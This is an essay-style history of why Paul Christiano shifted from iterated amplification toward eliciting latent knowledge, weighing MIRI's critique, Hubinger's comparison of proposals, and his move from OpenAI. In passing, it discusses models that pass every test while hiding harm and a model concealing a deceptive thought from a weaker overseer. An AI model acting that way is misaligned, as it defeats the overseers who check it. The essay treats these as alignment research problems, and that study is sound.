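A reply Christiano wrote in June 2020 is some evidence against the explanation that he lost faith in amplification. A commenter on *Inaccessible Information* had asked whether he had become more pessimistic about the proposal or was only explaining doubts he already had. He answered that the post "doesn't reflect me becoming more pessimistic about iterated amplification or alignment overall". He was trying to pin down the hard cases for amplification, and he suspected that they would be hard for other strategies too.

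Yet in the same post he had written that he didn't find it very plausible that amplification or debate could be a scalable solution on its own. The two statements are consistent if he had for some time not been counting on amplification alone. His conversation with AI Impacts ten months earlier supports this. He said he doubted the eventual algorithm would look anything like the pseudocode one could write for amplification at the time, but he expected the work to be useful anyway, because other approaches to alignment would probably share many of its subproblems.

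His numerical estimates don't show a loss of confidence in alignment either. In July 2018, he put the chance that aligning AI is a task that scales well at more than 1/3. In August 2019, he told AI Impacts that there was at least a one-in-three chance that researchers could solve the problem on paper in advance, a chance he thought MIRI would put at little more than zero. In March 2021, he gave himself a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure he could think of. He later told Filan that the chance of a nice algorithm for safely doing something like deep learning was about 50–50.

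These estimates are for different questions, and he warned AI Impacts that all his numbers were "very made up". But if MIRI had been winning him over, at least some of the estimates would probably have fallen.

The exchange with the commenter shows that the new limit affected more of the old proposal than it might seem. Christiano had long hoped that an AI could keep a person safe and in control without knowing all her values, as long as it knew what she would want in the short term if she thought about it.

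The commenter guessed that even this might be inaccessible, and Christiano agreed. What she would want depends on how good her situation actually is. Suppose she runs a shipping firm and asks her AI for whatever puts the firm in the strongest position by next year. One port contract looks better on every figure she can check, but the AI's network has detected signs that the other party is manipulating her. If nobody can extract that information from the network, she will choose the wrong contract, while a rival whose AI simply acts on such signs will avoid that mistake.

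The commenter had raised a similar worry in an earlier discussion, asking what happens if the user doesn't realise that some kind of resource is valuable. Christiano agreed that the two points were similar. So if outside criticism influenced him, the readers who questioned him in comment threads may deserve some of the credit, along with Yudkowsky.

### How much credit MIRI can claim

The case for MIRI's influence starts with the 2018 exchange. Christiano wrote that the difficulties were all legitimate and that he largely agreed with Yudkowsky's account of them, "though not his account of my current beliefs". That passage alone might suggest that he would change direction within a few months.

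But he did not accept Yudkowsky's view of how hard the problems would be. His impression was that Yudkowsky expected them to be about as hard as solving alignment from scratch, and he did not clearly understand why. He described himself as "making continuous significant progress rather than being stuck". He agreed that the problems were difficult in the sense that somebody would have to make progress on them, but he saw no evidence that they were difficult in the way that P versus NP, a famous unsolved problem in computer science, is.

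The next argument for MIRI is that its objections resemble the limits Christiano later described. Some of them do:

| MIRI's objection in 2018 | Closest difficulty in Christiano's work of 2020 and 2021 | Earlier versions |
|---|---|---|
| A team of aligned members may not be aligned | None among his stated reasons; the ELK report assumes that the assistants are honest | In 2017 he noted that errors might grow along the chain of agents |
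| Short-lived workers may never reach a deep idea | Gradient descent may learn some things more cheaply than any process resembling science | His 2016 example of a textbook on general relativity |
| Training for a checkable property leaves room for hidden harm | A model that tells its trainer what she will believe can pass every test | Informed oversight, part of his answer to Yudkowsky in 2018 |
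| Words leave out much of what makes a mind skilled | Inaccessible information | His 2016 example of a random rule that helps to predict the world |
| None in the memo | Obfuscated arguments | Irving had raised the general worry years before the experiments |

The match is closest in the fourth row, where Yudkowsky and Christiano had both noticed that a long list of explicit steps can leave out most of what an expert knows. Yudkowsky made this point in July 2018 with the example of learning Go by playing it. Two years later, Christiano wrote that scientific theories didn't worry him much, since they are usually simple, but that intuitions did. Someone may feel that Alice dislikes her, that a piece of code will be hard to maintain, or that one tower of cards is steadier than another, and may have little to say in support except that such feelings have usually been right.

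Still, the resemblance is weak evidence that Yudkowsky influenced Christiano, because Christiano had published his own version first. He connected inaccessible information to his original post on capability amplification, which is older than both of Yudkowsky's statements. The 2018 arguments may have made him take the example more seriously, but nothing he said confirms it.

Between two rounds of argument with Yudkowsky, Christiano gave up on large ensembles of predictors and became more optimistic about proving things about a model or looking inside it. The timing is consistent with Yudkowsky having influenced him, though Christiano didn't say what had changed his mind. Ensembles were only one possible way of making a model reliable, so he could drop them and keep the rest of his approach.

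### What Christiano thought of MIRI's case in 2019

Seventeen months after Yudkowsky wrote the memo, Christiano described it to AI Impacts as a post on why he "in particular was doomed". Its arguments had clearly not persuaded him.

He thought MIRI would still ask why an amplified agent should be aligned at all, and would say that he had only moved the core difficulty elsewhere. He agreed that he needed to establish something, but not that MIRI had identified a core difficulty every scheme must run into, because he had seen too few serious candidate solutions fail for anybody to know that. He said that more than once he had thought about something MIRI would have defended as a hard obstruction and found things to do about it. The obstruction might still exist, he said, but it was no longer obvious where.

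He also thought MIRI had conceded a lot over the previous four years on outer alignment, the problem of finding a goal that would be good for an AI to pursue. He said its researchers had not really engaged with even the clearest statement of his hopes from two years before. He took part of the blame, since he could have made the statement clearer.

Yudkowsky would surely have described this argument differently, but Christiano's account is good evidence of what Christiano himself thought. It suggests he believed his critics had missed his best case, so he was unlikely to abandon it because of them.

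His interview with Filan is even harder to reconcile with the idea that MIRI drove the move. Christiano took MIRI's central claim to be that an AI's knowledge and aims develop together, because a mind becomes intelligent in the service of some goal. He then said that his own work, as of 2021, was mostly on *other* reasons why the two could be hard to separate.

### Whom the later documents credit

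If Yudkowsky's 2018 memo had been decisive, one might expect the documents that mark the move to mention it. *Inaccessible Information* mentions MIRI, but only as another group without a solution. The ELK report gives MIRI much more credit. In its opening footnotes, Christiano and colleagues cite six earlier discussions of similar problems, at least two of them in papers that MIRI published. The memo isn't one of the six, which are all about matching an AI's concepts to ours or getting it to care about the world instead of its sensors.

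The ELK report credits MIRI with earlier work on the problem it takes up, which is how an AI represents the world. That is a real intellectual debt, but it is little evidence of whether MIRI's critique of amplification had succeeded. A missing citation is also only weak evidence that the critique had no influence, since researchers often absorb an argument and forget where they met it.

### A MIRI researcher's assessment

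At least one person at MIRI, Hubinger, still thought amplification was worth considering in May 2020. Five of the eleven proposals he compared have "amplification" in their names. He used Amp(*M*) to mean a person who answers questions with the help of a model *M*. In the simplest version, developers train *M* to imitate Amp(*M*), and the person uses an earlier version of the model to help her check the new one periodically for signs of deception.

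Hubinger judged each proposal on whether its goal was good, whether training would produce a model that really pursued that goal, and whether the method could compete on cost and ability. On the first point he leaned towards Christiano. The ideal limit, HCH, consists entirely of people whom developers can choose and instruct, so Hubinger thought it should be possible to ensure that all the optimization comes from them rather than from ideas that spread because they are good at spreading. He accepted that people in HCH might still carry out a harmful policy, by accident or on purpose.

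On ability, he treated Yudkowsky's second objection as an open question. In his view, amplification would fail to compete if hard problems need intuitive flashes of insight that trees of people can't reproduce, but it should compete well if a person can always break a hard task into easier ones.

He also found a tension that Yudkowsky had not stressed. The overseer is always at least as strong as the models that the new model learns to copy. But to be practical to run, the new model has to compress a whole team's work into much less computation, and this might make it stronger than its overseer. Even an overseer that remained stronger might miss a deceptive thought, if hiding one turned out to be easier than finding it.

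Hubinger was speaking for himself, and he warned that his versions of the proposals might differ from their inventors'. But he treated as open several questions that Yudkowsky had answered with a firm no. If the memo had not convinced a colleague at MIRI, it seems unlikely to have convinced Christiano.

### Leaving OpenAI

Christiano told TIME that he left OpenAI in 2021 because he thought his greatest comparative advantage was in theoretical research. He said he had spent four years on experiments largely because empirical alignment work was undeveloped and he could help get it started.

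The timing was also partly due to a number of his collaborators leaving around the same time to found Anthropic, which gave him more reason to work with people outside OpenAI and less reason to talk to people inside it. He also thought a little about policy, because he saw value in having people whom the public doesn't see as partisans of a lab. But he said that "definitely the biggest thing was wanting to return to theoretical research".

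These reasons explain why he changed jobs but not why he changed topics, because he could have worked on the theory of amplification after the move. They do help to explain why the next phase looked so different. He told Filan that he had mostly written code for years, until about a year before the interview, and that now "I just stare at whiteboards".

In 2018 he had told Yudkowsky that the obvious way to settle their disagreement was to run the experiment. As a theorist working alone, he wouldn't run it himself, so the change of job probably made it less likely that anybody would test amplification on the tasks where the two men disagreed. This is an inference from what he did next, not something he said.

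His practical work at OpenAI had also been drawing him away from amplification for some time. TIME calls him one of the principal architects of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's outputs and the model learns to produce what they prefer. The first project used simulated robots and games, and the next step was to adapt the method to language models. He explained to Filan that the method needs a person who can tell which of two attempts is better. Amplification is meant for tasks where a person can't make that judgment.

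Without help, a human evaluator could judge most of what language models could do before 2021. This may partly explain why the simpler method of training directly on human judgments spread, while amplification remained mostly theoretical. Summaries of whole novels were an exception.

### What happened at Ought

Ought, the non-profit that had tested factored cognition with human participants, changed direction in the same period. Christiano, who was still on its board when he spoke to Filan, described its work at the time as turning large language models into tools that are useful to people.

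He didn't say why Ought had changed direction. Disappointing trials are one possible reason, and the arrival of language models that could do useful work is another. Without Ought's own account, only the timing connects its change with his. Whatever the reason, a group set up to find out whether people can split up hard problems was now working on something else.

But Ought's trials could not have removed the main limit that Christiano named. Even if groups of people had solved every problem Ought gave them, a network might still have learned things that no group would reach by reasoning.

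### A standard that amplification could not meet

Christiano's insistence on a strategy that works in the worst case explains more of the move than Ought does. The ELK report shows how strict this standard is. Christiano and colleagues test a strategy by supposing that the AI reasons with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables in which arrows show which ones depend on which. The AI fixes the variables it can observe, such as the first part of a video, and works out probabilities for the others. They acknowledge that a real network will be messier. But some network might reason this way at least some of the time, and if one does, the strategy "is not allowed to fail".

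By that standard, one coherent story in which a network has inaccessible knowledge is enough to rule out amplification as a complete solution. An engineer would want to know how often such knowledge matters and whether it matters before AI has changed the world. Christiano knew this, and called his standard "just a methodological choice by me". He said that most people care more about whether an algorithm actually works.

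He even told Filan it was fairly plausible that a competent team that cared about alignment would get a good outcome by carrying out the best existing practices well. He also warned that his reason for working on theory wasn't always that he thought it mattered most. His choice of topic is therefore a poor guide to what he expected to work. He could think that something like amplification would probably get people through the first dangerous years and still spend his time on cases where it fails.

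He had been looking for obstructions, however artificial, since 2016, so the standard did not come from his new job. It did not come from MIRI in any obvious way either, although MIRI's researchers shared his dislike of methods that work only until a system becomes powerful enough.

The flaws did not force Christiano to move on. Irving had worried about obfuscated arguments for longer than Christiano had, but he kept working on debate and accepted, for the time being, rules that can establish a true claim only if the argument for it is stable. Christiano had instead looked for a strategy with no such exceptions.
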